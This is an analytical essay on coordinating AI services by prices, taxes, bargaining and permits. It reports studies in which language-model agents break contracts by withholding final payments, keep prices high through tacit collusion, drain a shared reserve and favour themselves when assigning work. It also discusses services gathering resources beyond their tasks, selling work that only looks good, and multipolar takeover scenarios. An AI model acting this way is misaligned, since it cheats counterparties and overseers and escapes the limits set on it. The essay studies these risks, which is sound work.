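These are worst cases, which can be avoided by knowing something about the values beforehand. If all the buyers meet the gross substitutes condition, one price per item is enough, and Nisan and Segal show that those prices can be found with a manageable amount of communication. Under a slightly weaker condition, that each extra item adds less value the more items a buyer already has, the exact problem is still exponentially hard. When the items are identical, an exact solution can require communicating as many numbers as there are items,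 but for any chosen accuracy the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the number of items.

One hour of compute is much like another, and the same is true of tokens and units of storage, so a few prices can allocate these resources nearly perfectly. Prices often work very poorly for the parts of a design, because the value of one choice depends on many of the others.

### What the number leaves out

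Tin users don't need to know the reason for a shortage to decide how much tin to use today, but they may need to know it for longer-term decisions. The price of compute rose to 0.667 both when a large contract made forecasts more valuable and when a quarter of the machines failed. If the machines will be back tomorrow, the translation service should postpone whatever can wait. If the contract runs for a year, waiting won't help and the company should rent more machines. Tonight's price is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough on its own to decide between waiting and renting.

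Nobody can bid for a good that is not yet listed. A high price for clean drafts gives people a reason to look for ways to make them, but they cannot learn from the price that a glossary might help. Someone has to think of the glossary and offer it for sale before the market can show whether it is worth the cost.

A consistent design is also hard to reach by prices alone. The handover time in the earlier example converged because each service could move its copy by a few minutes as the price changed, but file formats cannot be adjusted gradually. If ten services each choose one of three formats, there are 59,049 possible designs, and a format that suits one service may be useless if its neighbours choose differently. Thirty prices, one for each combination of service and format, cannot in general represent how the choices depend on one another. A single message naming the standard format would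 solve the problem, provided that the sender has chosen well.

Prices for future needs could fill some of these gaps. If next month's compute had a price tonight, a lasting shortage would raise that price, while a one-night failure would not. In the Arrow-Debreu model, the standard theory of general equilibrium, the guarantee that clearing prices exist relies on *complete markets*, in which people can trade every good for every date and every possible set of circumstances. In a 2004 note, *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness?*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi observes that traders in such markets would have to track a vast number of prices, and that taking part in markets is costly. Complete markets might therefore replace one planner's impossible knowledge problem with unbearable transaction costs for a great many traders.

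The number of prices needed grows quickly, even for one company. Suppose ten yes-or-no events affect the value of compute, such as whether a release slips or a machine fails. These events can combine in 1,024 ways, so setting a separate price for each combination on each of the next 30 nights would take 30,720 prices for compute alone.

Shalizi conjectures, without proof, that adding markets reduces what any centre has to know but increases what each participant has to follow. He calls this a "seriously underbaked thought", and adds that a fair comparison must hold the quality of the result fixed, since an incomplete set of markets could still do better than a badly informed planner.

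A program can easily store 30,720 prices, which weakens part of this argument. Software helps less with the rest, because a price for compute on the 19th that applies only if the release slips is useful only if somebody has thought of that case and is willing to trade on it. With three services, most of those markets would never receive a bid. It would usually be easier for the testing service to send a message when the release slips.

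### Someone has to know it first

People usually cite the knowledge problem as a reason to prefer prices to an integrator, but it also implies that prices coordinate well only under certain conditions. Traders must already have relevant local knowledge, be able to look for new opportunities, and be free to act on what they find. The shipper, for example, finds half-empty ships by working among them.

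A bounded AI service, by contrast, may start a job knowing only what the client told it. In that case, the client could have made the tradeoff directly, and the service's bid adds nothing new. The service gains local knowledge only by doing the work, as when the translation service discovers that half of a manual repeats last year's edition. A price system can use that discovery only if the service can change its demand mid-job, and a service with a narrow task may have no way to offer the saving to anyone else.

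Reporting to a centre is also harder for people than for software, because a person often cannot put a feel for local conditions into words, while a company can copy a program's files and logs in full. One experiment suggests that gathering the facts helps a great deal when they fit into a single model's input. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 language models on 65 tasks in which the necessary facts could be spread over a group. Groups of agents with scattered facts answered correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The groups settled too early on what everyone already knew, because the agents did not consider that others might know things they had not yet said.

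Those agents talked rather than traded, so the result is not direct evidence against prices. But a price would not have supplied the missing facts either. If each member of a group knows of a different fault in a supplier, bids could show that confidence in the supplier is low, but nobody would learn which faults to fix. For work that depends on combining facts, a shared document may be more useful than a market.

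Much of the relevant knowledge is about what a person wants, so it isn't in any file. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away. Each had a short chat with Claude about their reading, and an agent then pitched, haggled and made deals with other people's agents on an open trading floor. The participants also ranked ten books so that the researchers could compare each agent's ranking with its user's.

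The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, but random guesses would agree on half. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the average agent got about 27 right, against 22 or 23 by chance. The agents traded well with the information they had, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about their users. When the researchers reran the trading floors with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did.

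Better bargaining cannot make up for a poor ranking, because the agent will still bargain for the wrong book. The models in *MarketBench* misjudged their own costs, whereas this agent misjudged the user's tastes and could have reduced the error by asking more questions. Each question takes some of the user's time, though, and saving time is one reason to use an agent. For the company's three services, the equivalent error would be a mismatch between the weights 1, 2 and 3 and what the managers want from the night's work.

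### When the other side's values are known

Giving agents more information can do harm in a market. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models in markets where only the amount of information changed. One was a *double auction*, in which both buyers and sellers name prices. Three buyers each wanted one unit of a good and three sellers each had one. All six named a price once, at the same time. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price, and trading stopped at the first pair whose bid was too low.

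In one version, the agents learned the order of the buyers by value and of the sellers by cost. In another, they also learned every exact value and cost. These are some of the results over 30 markets, as a percentage of the highest total gain:

| Model | Order only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
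| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |

The auction still paired the right buyers and sellers despite the extra information. For GPT-5.1, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, the pairs could still have produced over 99% of the possible gains if every profitable pair had traded. But with exact figures, sellers running on every model set their asking prices further above their costs, and buyers on every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their values.

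Suppose a buyer values a unit at 100 and the seller's cost is 40. If neither knows the other's figure, the buyer might bid 75 and the seller ask 65, and they would trade at 70. If each does know, the seller may ask 90 and the buyer may bid 50, and they miss a trade worth 60 to them together. In markets where even the last worthwhile trade had a wide margin between value and cost, knowing the exact figures reduced the number of completed trades for nine of the ten models. Where that margin was narrow, it increased the number for several models.

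The agents could bid only once, so a market with several rounds might recover some of the lost trades. The harm also occurred when different models faced each other. Erdogan and colleagues tested all six pairings of four of the models, and every pairing did worse with exact figures, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

A bargaining test with one buyer and one seller shows the same temptation more directly. When the two could exchange only one offer and one reply, GPT-5.1 sellers who made the offer took an average of 68.8% of the gains if they knew only whether a profitable price existed, and 97.3% if they knew the buyer's exact value. With four messages, exact figures raised GPT-5.1's rate of agreement from 70% to 93.3% but made the agreements far more lopsided. A lopsided deal loses no total value, but an owner who expects one has less reason to join the market.

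Exact values can also reveal better trades than an order of preference can, especially when the trades are complicated. When two agents traded two kinds of resources, the effect of knowing the other side's exact values instead of only its order of preference depended on the model. GPT-6 Sol's gains fell from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten kinds of resources, nine of the ten models did better with exact values. GPT-5.1's gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4%, while GPT-6 Sol's barely changed. An order of preference is enough to find a good swap between two kinds of resources, but it helps little with ten because there are too many possible swaps.

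Erdogan and colleagues also tried a mediator designed to find the largest total gain that both agents would accept. With exact values, the mediator came close to the best possible outcome. On the same markets, agents who negotiated directly did better without exact values than with them. A company whose services have different owners could therefore collect exact values in one place and keep them from rival bidders. The program that received the values would hold much of the information an integrator would have, and the owners would have to trust it not to pass them on.

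## What happens to harms and benefits that nobody pays for?

A program that collects exact values from every service can still settle on a bad plan if one service's work affects another in a way that has no price.

### Two services that both follow the rules

Suppose the company adds a coding service, which writes changes to a program overnight, and a maintenance service, which repairs whatever those changes break. Compute costs $2 an hour. Writing *q* changes takes *q* hours and is worth 14*q* − *q*² dollars, so coding keeps adding changes until one more would be worth only the $2 it costs, which happens at 6. But coding works fast, and each change leaves two hours of cleanup. Maintenance pays $4 for those hours, and its other work is worth $40 a night. After both services have paid for compute, the results are:

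| Changes per night | Gain to coding | Gain to maintenance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $36 | $16 | $52 |
| 5 | $35 | $20 | $55 |
| 4 | $32 | $24 | $56 |
| 3 | $27 | $28 | $55 |

Both services respond correctly to the price of compute, but the company loses $4 a night because the fifth and sixth changes together bring the coding service $4 and cost the maintenance service $8.

In dual decomposition terms, the designer left out a cross-effect. Maintenance's gain is 40 − 4*q*, so it depends on coding's choice of *q*. If maintenance treats *q* as fixed, the price-setter's usual check fails too. Neither service can do better on its own at the current price, so the upper bound is $52, the same as the plan's value, and the plan looks like the best one.

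The fix is the same one used earlier for the handover time. Maintenance gets its own copy of *q*, and any difference between its copy and coding's has a price. That price settles at $4 per change, and coding then writes 4 changes.

Some cross-effects involve far more than two services. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts congestion on shared AI capacity as an externality. On OpenRouter, which gives access to many models, weekly use grew from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026.

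### Charging for the harm

The oldest remedy is a tax, which the economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) defines it as a charge per unit equal to the marginal external cost, meaning the harm one more unit does to others. With a tax of $4 per change, coding writes 4 changes and pays $16.

Someone has to estimate the $4, but a rough estimate is often good enough because the loss grows with the square of the error. A tax of $2 leads to 5 changes and recovers $3 of the $4 loss. A tax of $8 leads to 2 changes and a total of $52, no better than no tax, so any tax between zero and $8 is an improvement. *The AI Layoff Trap* reaches a similar conclusion about firms that automate too many jobs and so reduce the incomes of their own customers.

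Choosing what to tax is easier to get wrong. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) discusses taxes on data-centre electricity, carbon emissions, the amount of computation a company uses, and the tokens it sells. These are all fairly easy to measure, but some are only proxies for harm. Under a tax on hours, coding would pay twice as much for a careful two-hour change that left no cleanup as for the hasty one-hour change.

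Where the tax money goes also matters. Suppose a $6 tool would halve the cleanup, saving $8 a night at 4 changes. If the company used the tax to reimburse maintenance for its cleanup costs, maintenance would have no reason to buy the tool.

A tax changes behaviour only if whoever pays it can respond. In the simulations in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), taxing agents for expected harm reduced their earnings but did not make their interactions safer, because the agents did not adapt. A tax was more effective in *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025), which modelled households that could farm or fish and calculated which strategies would be stable at each tax rate. The tax kept households doing both activities, whereas without it they fell back on one. When language models chose the strategies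 instead, prompts that encouraged altruism did not have this effect. A bounded service that works in a fixed way would probably pay the tax and carry on as before, so the tax should fall on whoever can redesign the service.

### Bargaining over the harm

Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties might solve the problem themselves. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (Lü, 2025) gives the usual version of the idea, which is that rational agents will reach the best allocation on their own if property rights are well defined and there are no transaction costs.

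| Who has the right | Without a deal | A possible deal | Coding ends with | Maintenance ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding may write any number of changes | 6 changes | Maintenance pays $6 for a cut to 4 | $38 | $18 |
| Maintenance may refuse changes | None | Coding pays $24 to write 4 | $8 | $48 |

Either way the total is $56, and no outsider has to estimate the harm because maintenance already knows its own costs. But who holds the rights makes a $30 difference to each service, so somebody has to assign them first. The assignment also affects behaviour, because if coding has the right to make unlimited mess, it can threaten to make more in order to be paid to stop.

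Bargaining usually fails because it is expensive to find everyone affected, agree on terms and enforce them. In the essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, argues that AI agents could make most of this very cheap. A delivery truck's agent might face a higher charge to enter a street where a child has asthma, and either pay the residents or take another route. If a neighbour were in labour, the residents' agents could waive the charge at once.

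Making negotiation easier does not remove the incentive to hold out for more. If a project needs every resident's consent, each can demand most of the profit. Krier suggests that residents pool their agents, which would privately collect the least each person would accept and then make one joint offer with the same payment for everyone. Krier thinks honesty would then be the best policy, since exaggerating can only block the deal, but sometimes a resident gains by blocking it. Suppose two neighbours would put up with some noise for $10 and $30, and a builder offers $50, split equally. The deal is worth making because the offer exceeds the $40 they require in total. But the second neighbour would get only $25, and so does better to claim $45 and block it. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, which charge each bidder for its effect on the others, would remove that incentive, but the money paid in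 may not equal the money paid out. Krier also proposes taxing people on the prices they name, which would make such claims costly.

Agents must also make good deals and keep them. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had three recent models negotiate catering contracts and then carry out similar contracts over 11 simulated weeks. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but in one setting with very unpredictable supplies, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that on average left both sides better off. When carrying out contracts as a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke them in 90% of games against a supplier programmed to keep its side, typically by withholding the last payment once all the goods had arrived. The lowest rate of breach for any model in either role was 16%. Nothing enforced these contracts,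 and the prompts told the agents only to maximise their own gains. Instructions not to cheat, or a reminder that the parties would deal with each other again, cut the rates to between 2.8% and 13.1%.

Automatic enforcement of agreements helps. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested six older models in a board game in which players may need each other's chips to reach the goal. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% when software carried out the agreed transfers, and 46% when a language model interpreted the agreement from the negotiation transcript. Agents with the looser, interpreted contracts tended to assume that the contract covered everything they needed, and then traded too little.

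If one company runs both services, it could make the transfers automatic, so enforcement should be easy. Between companies, courts would still be needed to enforce the agents' contracts, as Krier accepts.

### A market in the side effect

The company could also create a market for the harm. Suppose a second coding service gains 8*q* − *q*² from *q* changes after compute costs, and each of its changes also causes $4 of cleanup. The best plan is 4 changes from the first service and 2 from the second. If the company issues 6 permits, each allowing one change, and gives each service 3, the first will buy one from the second, because a fourth change is worth $5 to the first service and a third is worth only $3 to the second.

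The permits supply the missing coupling constraint, and trading them sets the price of that constraint. But someone still has to choose the number 6, which takes the same knowledge of the harm as setting a tax. Trading also treats one unit of harm as interchangeable with another. When units are not interchangeable, fixed limits may be more efficient than tradable ones, according to *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*. For example, a company would not want a permit for careless changes to its help pages to cover careless changes to its payment system.

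A market can break down when the party being harmed owns the rights and can sell as many as it likes, as the economist David Starrett showed in 1972. Suppose maintenance owned the rights, so that the price reflected its own costs. Each change would cost it $4 until it had lost the $40 that its work is worth. After 10 changes it might as well close, and further changes would cost it nothing. At a price of $4, it would keep $40 by selling 4 rights and staying open, but it could collect $400 by closing and selling 100. At any price above zero, it would rather close and sell without limit. At zero it would sell none while coding wanted 6, so no price clears the market.

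The cause is a loss of convexity. Maintenance's gain falls steadily and then goes flat, so the curve bends upwards at 10 changes. Diminishing returns would rule out that bend. Capping the number of rights at 10 restores the clearing price of $4, but someone outside the market has to set the cap.

The same bend causes trouble for taxes. If coding's gain rose to 24*q* − *q*², a $4 tax would lead to 10 changes, worth $140 to coding before tax, and maintenance would just break even. Closing maintenance and dropping the tax would be worth $144. The harm to maintenance justifies the tax only while maintenance is open, so measuring that harm under the current plan cannot settle which plan is better. Someone has to compare the total value of the two plans, which is an integrator's job.

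### Work that everyone can use

Side effects can also be good. Documentation, tests and reusable tools help many services, and one service's use of them doesn't leave less for the others. Economists call such things *public goods*.

Suppose three services each gain ln(*h*) from *h* hours that any of them spends on documentation, and an hour costs 0.5, as in the compute example. One service will spend 2 hours, because another hour would cost more than it would add to that service's gain. The other two will spend none, since they can use the same documentation. The total gain after costs would then be 1.08. It would be highest, at 2.38, if the services spent 6 hours, where one more hour is worth 1/6 to each service and therefore 0.5 to all three together, which equals its cost.

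An ordinary price per reader does not fix this, because another reader adds no cost and any charge turns away some who would have benefited. The "patents" that let agents charge for their methods in the labour market described earlier have the same problem. In theory, a personal price for each service works. If each pays 1/6 per hour, the payments cover the cost and every service would choose exactly 6 hours. But services with different needs would require different prices, and a service with its own interests could claim that documentation is useless to it, pay nothing and read it anyway.

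A company that owns all three services can subsidise the documentation work instead. If it pays two thirds of the cost, one service acting alone will spend 6 hours on it. The company needs to know roughly how much the other services benefit. It also has to check the quality, because an hourly subsidy pays the same amount even if the documentation is useless.

### A price or a limit

If the company knew every cost and benefit, it could set the right tax or simply order the right amount, with the same result. The economist Martin Weitzman asked which does better when costs are uncertain, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). Let *q* be the amount of harm that a service avoids, *B*(*q*) the benefit of avoiding it and *C*(*q*) the cost. The company must announce either a price per unit or a fixed amount before it learns the exact cost. To a close approximation, the advantage of the price is:

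σ² × (*B*″ + *C*″) / (2*C*″²)

Here σ² is the variance of marginal cost, a measure of how uncertain it is. *C*″ is how fast marginal cost rises as the service avoids more harm. *B*″ is how fast marginal benefit changes, and it is negative because each additional unit of harm avoided does less good than the one before.

Take σ² = 1 and *C*″ = 1, and suppose each unit turns out to cost 1 more than expected. The service should then avoid slightly less harm. At a fixed price it cuts back by a full unit, and under a fixed limit it doesn't cut back at all:

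| *B*″ | Best cut | Loss under a price | Loss under a limit | Advantage of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| −3 | 0.25 | 1.13 | 0.13 | −1 |

When *B*″ is −3, damage rises steeply as the service relaxes. The price lets the service relax four times as much as it should, so the limit is better. When damage rises gently, the price is better because it lets the service save money when avoiding harm is expensive. Uncertainty about the benefit does not affect the comparison unless it is related to uncertainty about the cost.

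Having many services strengthens the case for prices, because a price gets the cheapest ones to do most of the work. With ten services whose costs vary independently, the last row's −1 becomes +0.35, if the combined cost curve and the uncertainty about each service stay the same. But if all ten always face the same cost surprises, the figure is −1 again. Ten copies of one model doing similar work may be close to that case.

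Weitzman doubted that prices have any general advantage. He wrote that companies almost never coordinate their own departments with internal prices, and that Ford and General Motors had tried it on a small scale and given up. He acknowledged that important externalities inside a firm might explain this, since they may be why the firm exists. Later work has strengthened the case for limits in some settings. In the basic model in Pizer and Prest's *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, where firms can trade permits over time and the government regularly revises the limits, prices are never better than limits.

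### Rare, large and hidden harms

Many of the harms that people worry about most from AI services cause damage that rises steeply. Weitzman's extreme example is a rescue that needs a certain number of aeroplanes. Offering a price for flights would attract the cheapest planes, but it would be disastrous if too few came. A company that must keep some machines free for emergencies should similarly reserve them outright.

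Measurement also matters. Weitzman pointed out that it is hard to record how much pollution seeps from an open-pit mine, but fairly simple to check which equipment the mine has installed. Likewise, it is hard to measure how much a coding service adds to the risk of a data leak, but easy to check whether it can read customer files.

Rare harms are difficult to price even when their size is known. If one job in 10,000 destroys a database worth $5 million, the right tax is $500 per job, but if the rate is one in 1,000, the right tax is $5,000. It could take thousands of jobs and several lost databases to find out which rate is correct. Billing the job's owner after an accident avoids the estimate, but if the owner has only $10,000, the expected payment at the one in 10,000 rate is $1 per job. Denying the service permission to delete databases is simpler and safer.

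Krier likewise excludes catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics, from bargaining and leaves them to the state. For common, modest harms that are easy to measure, such as network traffic, a price usually works better. A company can also combine a limit with a price by fixing the total and letting services trade shares of it.

### A shared reserve that ran dry

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models do when a shared resource has neither a price nor a limit. In each run, four copies of one model managed four electricity users for 24 rounds. Each user fell 2.75 kilowatt-hours short per round and could draw on a common reserve that held up to 60. The reserve refilled itself, fastest when it was half full. The agents could also switch off some of their demand or contribute spare energy, but they could not communicate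 or trade. They were told to keep their own service running throughout the run and warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone.

Total need was 11 kilowatt-hours per round. The researchers varied the fastest rate of refilling and measured how far, on average, the reserve fell below the half-full level:

| Model | Refills up to 13.75 | Up to 11.00 | Up to 10.00 | Up to 9.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
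| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 13% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 0.5% | 24% | 46% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 58% |

When the reserve refilled most slowly, the agents practically emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. They covered their needs early on, and over 90% of the energy they had to take from the outside grid came in the second half of the run.

To check whether this was avoidable, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what four purely self-interested users would do, and what a planner would do if it chose one policy for all four and counted the effects on everyone. The planner never let the reserve fall below half full. Selfish users who valued each round 5% less than the one before also preserved the reserve, but those who valued it 10% less drained it about as badly as the language models did. So selfishness alone does not explain the result, and the models acted as if they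 gave too little weight to their own future. More reasoning reduced Gemini's shortfall from 46% to 10% but did not help the other two models.

The study did not test any remedy. When the reserve refilled most slowly, the users needed to save or contribute only about 1.8 of the 11 kilowatt-hours per round. A charge for drawing on the reserve might have achieved this by making users account for the later harm when deciding how much to draw. All three models were fairly small or inexpensive, and each played only with copies of itself, so stronger or mixed groups might do better.

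### An AI that corrects prices

The law professor Edward Parson imagines a far larger remedy in *Max* (2020), a thought experiment about an AI with unlimited computing power that runs an economy. Parson considers three versions. In the first, the AI tells every firm what to produce. Parson rejects this because managers would still have private information and could cut quality or hide waste, however good the plan. In the second, the AI sets every price, including consumer prices and wages, which Oskar Lange's planning board would not have set, so the AI has to gather the information that markets would otherwise reveal. In the third, which Parson prefers, buyers and sellers agree on a price, and the AI then adds a tax or subsidy to each transaction for its effects on others.

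This third version is an integrator for side effects only. It needs information on what the steelworks does to the river and how much people care about the river, but not on why a buyer wants steel. Parson admits that current methods for estimating such values are crude, but expects the AI to do better with more data. Traders might also distort their prices if they know a correction is coming. Where the science is uncertain, the AI could start from a fixed limit on the harm and set taxes to meet it, much as a company would issue permits.

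An article from Human Progress, first published in the Wall Street Journal in July 2025, criticises Parson's proposal along with two others. It argues that real prices come only from people who bid with their own money and bear the cost of their mistakes, that an AI's data always describe the past, and that political pressure would distort the AI's inputs. The first point is strong against an AI that sets every price, but weaker against Parson's preferred version, which takes its starting prices from real trades. However, nobody trades the side effects, so the AI would have to estimate their value centrally, which brings back Hayek's objection that a centre lacks the local facts. The point about political pressure applies to any tax.

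A company could try the idea on a small scale with much less guesswork. A program could have the coding service write 4 changes on some nights and 6 on others. If maintenance then spent 8 hours on cleanup after 4 changes and 12 hours after 6, the program would set the tax at the cost of two hours of cleanup per change. It could repeat the trial whenever either service changed. Someone would still have to suspect a connection between the two services before running the trial, and the method wouldn't suit a harm as severe as losing a database, because the company would have to suffer the loss to measure it.

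## Would services coordinated by a market stay bounded?

Drexler's safety argument for bounded services was that a system with a short-term task gains nothing by acquiring resources for use after the task ends. A market can undermine this argument, because a service that keeps its earnings can spend them on later tasks. Other features of markets could help keep services bounded.

### The case for a market

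A budget limits what a service can do by limiting its spending, so the amount of compute it can buy varies with the price. With 3 credits and a price of 0.5 per hour, the forecasting service can buy at most 6 hours. If translation and testing had no work one night, the price would fall to 0.25 and the same 3 credits would buy all 12 hours. If the price is only a tool for calculation and no money changes hands, there is no budget. A company that needs a firm limit on a service's compute has to set one separately.

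Services also need little information. The translation service can choose its hours without seeing the sales figures or the unreleased software, so it has less to leak or misuse. But a service built on a general model starts with broad knowledge of business and computing, and can learn more by watching prices over time.

No service holds the whole plan, so a single faulty one cannot redirect all the work. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a broader version of this argument in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They think general AI may first appear as a "patchwork" of specialised agents, possibly without a central coordinator, and cite Drexler's services as a precedent. They suggest such a system may be easier to govern than one very capable agent, because overseers can see and regulate transactions between agents, whereas the reasoning inside a single model is opaque.

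Transactions also leave a record that people can inspect. An inspector could confirm that the forecasting service bought 6 hours at a price of 0.5, but would need other evidence to find out how the service used them.

### Money that outlasts the task

Suppose a translation service keeps a $1 profit from each job. After 100 jobs it has $100, which it could use to outbid rivals or buy up compute before they need it. It now has a use for resources after each job ends, which is what Drexler's argument ruled out. Selection can have a similar effect even if nobody designs a service to seek money. In Economy of Minds, for example, bankruptcy removes agents that do not bring in money, whatever goals their prompts give them.

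In most proposed markets, the money would belong to the service's owner, and the service could still stop when its job is done. This is a good reason to expect a single service to stay bounded. But an owner who keeps the versions that earn the most is also selecting for behaviour that gathers resources.

*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) tested how much it matters whether an agent's balance has consequences. Each simulated world had six identical language-model agents, which started with 38 units of "energy". An agent used 3 units a day plus 0.08 for each call to its model, and it shut down when it ran out. It could earn 14, 22 or 34 units by solving one of three cybersecurity puzzles offered each day. The agents could also exchange messages, give one another energy, and elect a leader who decided which agents got the puzzles.

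In four of these worlds, the agents still had energy balances, but running out had no effect. Agents made one transfer to each other in these worlds, compared with 41 in four matched worlds where running out did have an effect. Rescues, meaning transfers that kept another agent running, fell from 12 to none. Agents still competed for the puzzles. They promised access to puzzles 36 times, and five times an agent traded its vote for access. When Zhang and Shang instead deleted the instruction to survive but kept the shutdowns, rescues were about as common as before.

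This suggests that the consequences of a balance affect behaviour more than the wording of a prompt does, and that agents may compete for work even when wealth is useless. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from a few worlds and two model families that behaved differently. GPT agents accounted for 39 of the 40 lost transfers, and DeepSeek agents for the whole increase in promises. Leaders who controlled the puzzles also assigned themselves more of them than a random draw gave them, so whatever sets prices or assigns work should not compete for that work.

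### A goal that no service holds

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes several scenarios in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person or system being the cause. In one, automated companies trade more and more with one another until they form a self-sufficient "production web". Competition pushes every company to produce more, and making one company more cautious changes little because a rival takes over its role.

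Some alignment researchers doubt that this could happen if each company served its shareholders faithfully. Such a company could be fully automated and just as efficient, and it would have no reason to use its resources against the people it serves. They suspect an unstated assumption that the companies are already misaligned. But they accept that systems serving different users faithfully might still produce a result that is bad for everyone, as when several fishing fleets overfish the same sea.

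The coding and maintenance services described earlier are a small example of this. It is harder to say whether very capable systems would let such losses grow or would detect them and negotiate a solution.

A related dispute concerns whether a market amounts to a single agent, which would bring back the risks that separate services were meant to avoid. Suppose an outsider offers two deals:

- Translation gives up 1 hour of compute, and testing gains 2 gigabytes of storage.
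- Translation gains 3 hours, and testing gives up 2 gigabytes.

If each service can veto a deal that makes it worse off, both deals fail. Together the deals would have brought in 2 hours without giving anything up, so a single agent that owned everything would have accepted both. Some researchers conclude from examples like this that a group of agents does not generally act like one agent. Others reply that capable services would accept both deals and have translation pass an hour to testing, which leaves each with one more hour than before. If the market's rules did not allow such side deals, the services would look for another way to make them.

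The reply seems right for services that bargain well, and it weakens the safety case. The better the services are at finding joint gains, the more their combined behaviour resembles that of a single optimiser. Removing the integrator removes a visible decision-maker but leaves the optimisation in place. A manager can correct a single integrator program that neglects safety testing, but in a market someone first has to work out which prices or rules caused the neglect.

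### Paying for what looks good

A service that works for payment learns to produce whatever earns that payment, which may differ from what the buyer wants. In the earlier example of a manual, a careful translator could bid up to $7 for a clean draft. If the next buyer can't tell a careless translation from a careful one, a careless translator who spends only $0.50 can also sell the result for $9, and so can bid up to $8.50 and win the draft every time.

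Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh argue that market-based algorithms could help with several current problems in AI. Researchers have argued online over whether such markets could also keep AI aligned with what people want. Critics point out that human markets often do unintended harm on a large scale, and that no existing safeguard would hold against the most malicious agents. They also ask how a designer could ensure that the currency rewards things that are good rather than things that are only labeled good, a problem they expect to be worse than in ordinary training with backpropagation.

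Defenders answer that markets mostly give buyers what they want, and that failures come largely from transaction costs, including the difficulty of judging quality. They argue that the designer of a virtual market can remove many of these costs, and side effects too. In their view, the buyers should be human. Sellers may sometimes fool them, but if any method of oversight works, buyers will pay for its results, and services will learn to expect their work to be checked.

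This would help a client who cannot read the translated manual but can hire a reliable reviewer. It would help much less if the client cannot tell reliable reviewers from bad ones, because careless reviewers can then undercut careful ones in the same way. The claim about side effects is also too optimistic, since a designer can remove only those that somebody has noticed. However, the failures of human markets do not prove some critics' claim that such a system would certainly be catastrophically misaligned.

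### Sellers that keep prices high

Even when buyers can judge quality perfectly, they may pay too much. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets in which sellers offer identical goods and the cheapest seller makes every sale, or shares the sales with any others that match its price. A seller can always gain by slightly undercutting a rival, so the competitive price is close to cost. Most of the conventional pricing algorithms they tested eventually settled at that price, although some took millions of rounds.

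With language models, the result depended on the agents' setup. In one setup, an agent chose a new price every round after seeing the full history, including its rival's prices. In the other, it saw only a summary of its own results. Every 25 or 50 rounds, it produced a list of prices with a probability for each, and a program drew the actual prices from that list.

| Sellers | Buyers' share of the gains from trade |
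|---|---|
| Two agents with the full history | 15% |
| One agent with summaries, one conventional algorithm | 72–84% |
| Two agents with summaries | 95% |

A further test, in which the sellers' products differed slightly, helps explain the contrast. Bichler and colleagues measured prices on a scale from 0, the competitive price, to 1, the price that gives the sellers the highest joint profit. When an agent produced probabilities instead of a single price, the average stayed near 1. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved it, as did replacing the full history with a summary. The complete second setup, with updates every 50 rounds, lowered it to 0.13. Each figure is an average of five runs, and single runs varied widely, but the results clearly depended more on what the agents could see than on how they stated their prices.

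The sellers kept prices high without exchanging messages. Agents with the full history often wrote that undercutting now would lead the rival to charge less later, and 94% of their notes mentioned some such concern about the rival. Such notes do not always reflect how a model reached its decision. Tomašev and colleagues warn of this kind of silent collusion in *Distributional AGI Safety* and recommend watching trades for signs of it.

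Limiting what agents can see is not a complete remedy. Bichler and colleagues also paired an agent that had the full history with one that had summaries and updated every round. When both could see rival prices, prices stayed near the maximum of 0.36. When the second agent could not, it learned from its own sales that high prices were still profitable, and the average price was about 0.26. Adding sellers did not reliably help either. With three full-history agents, the price averaged 0.26 in the last 100 rounds, but with four it stayed at 0.36. These results come from single runs, so they show that such outcomes are possible but not how common they are.

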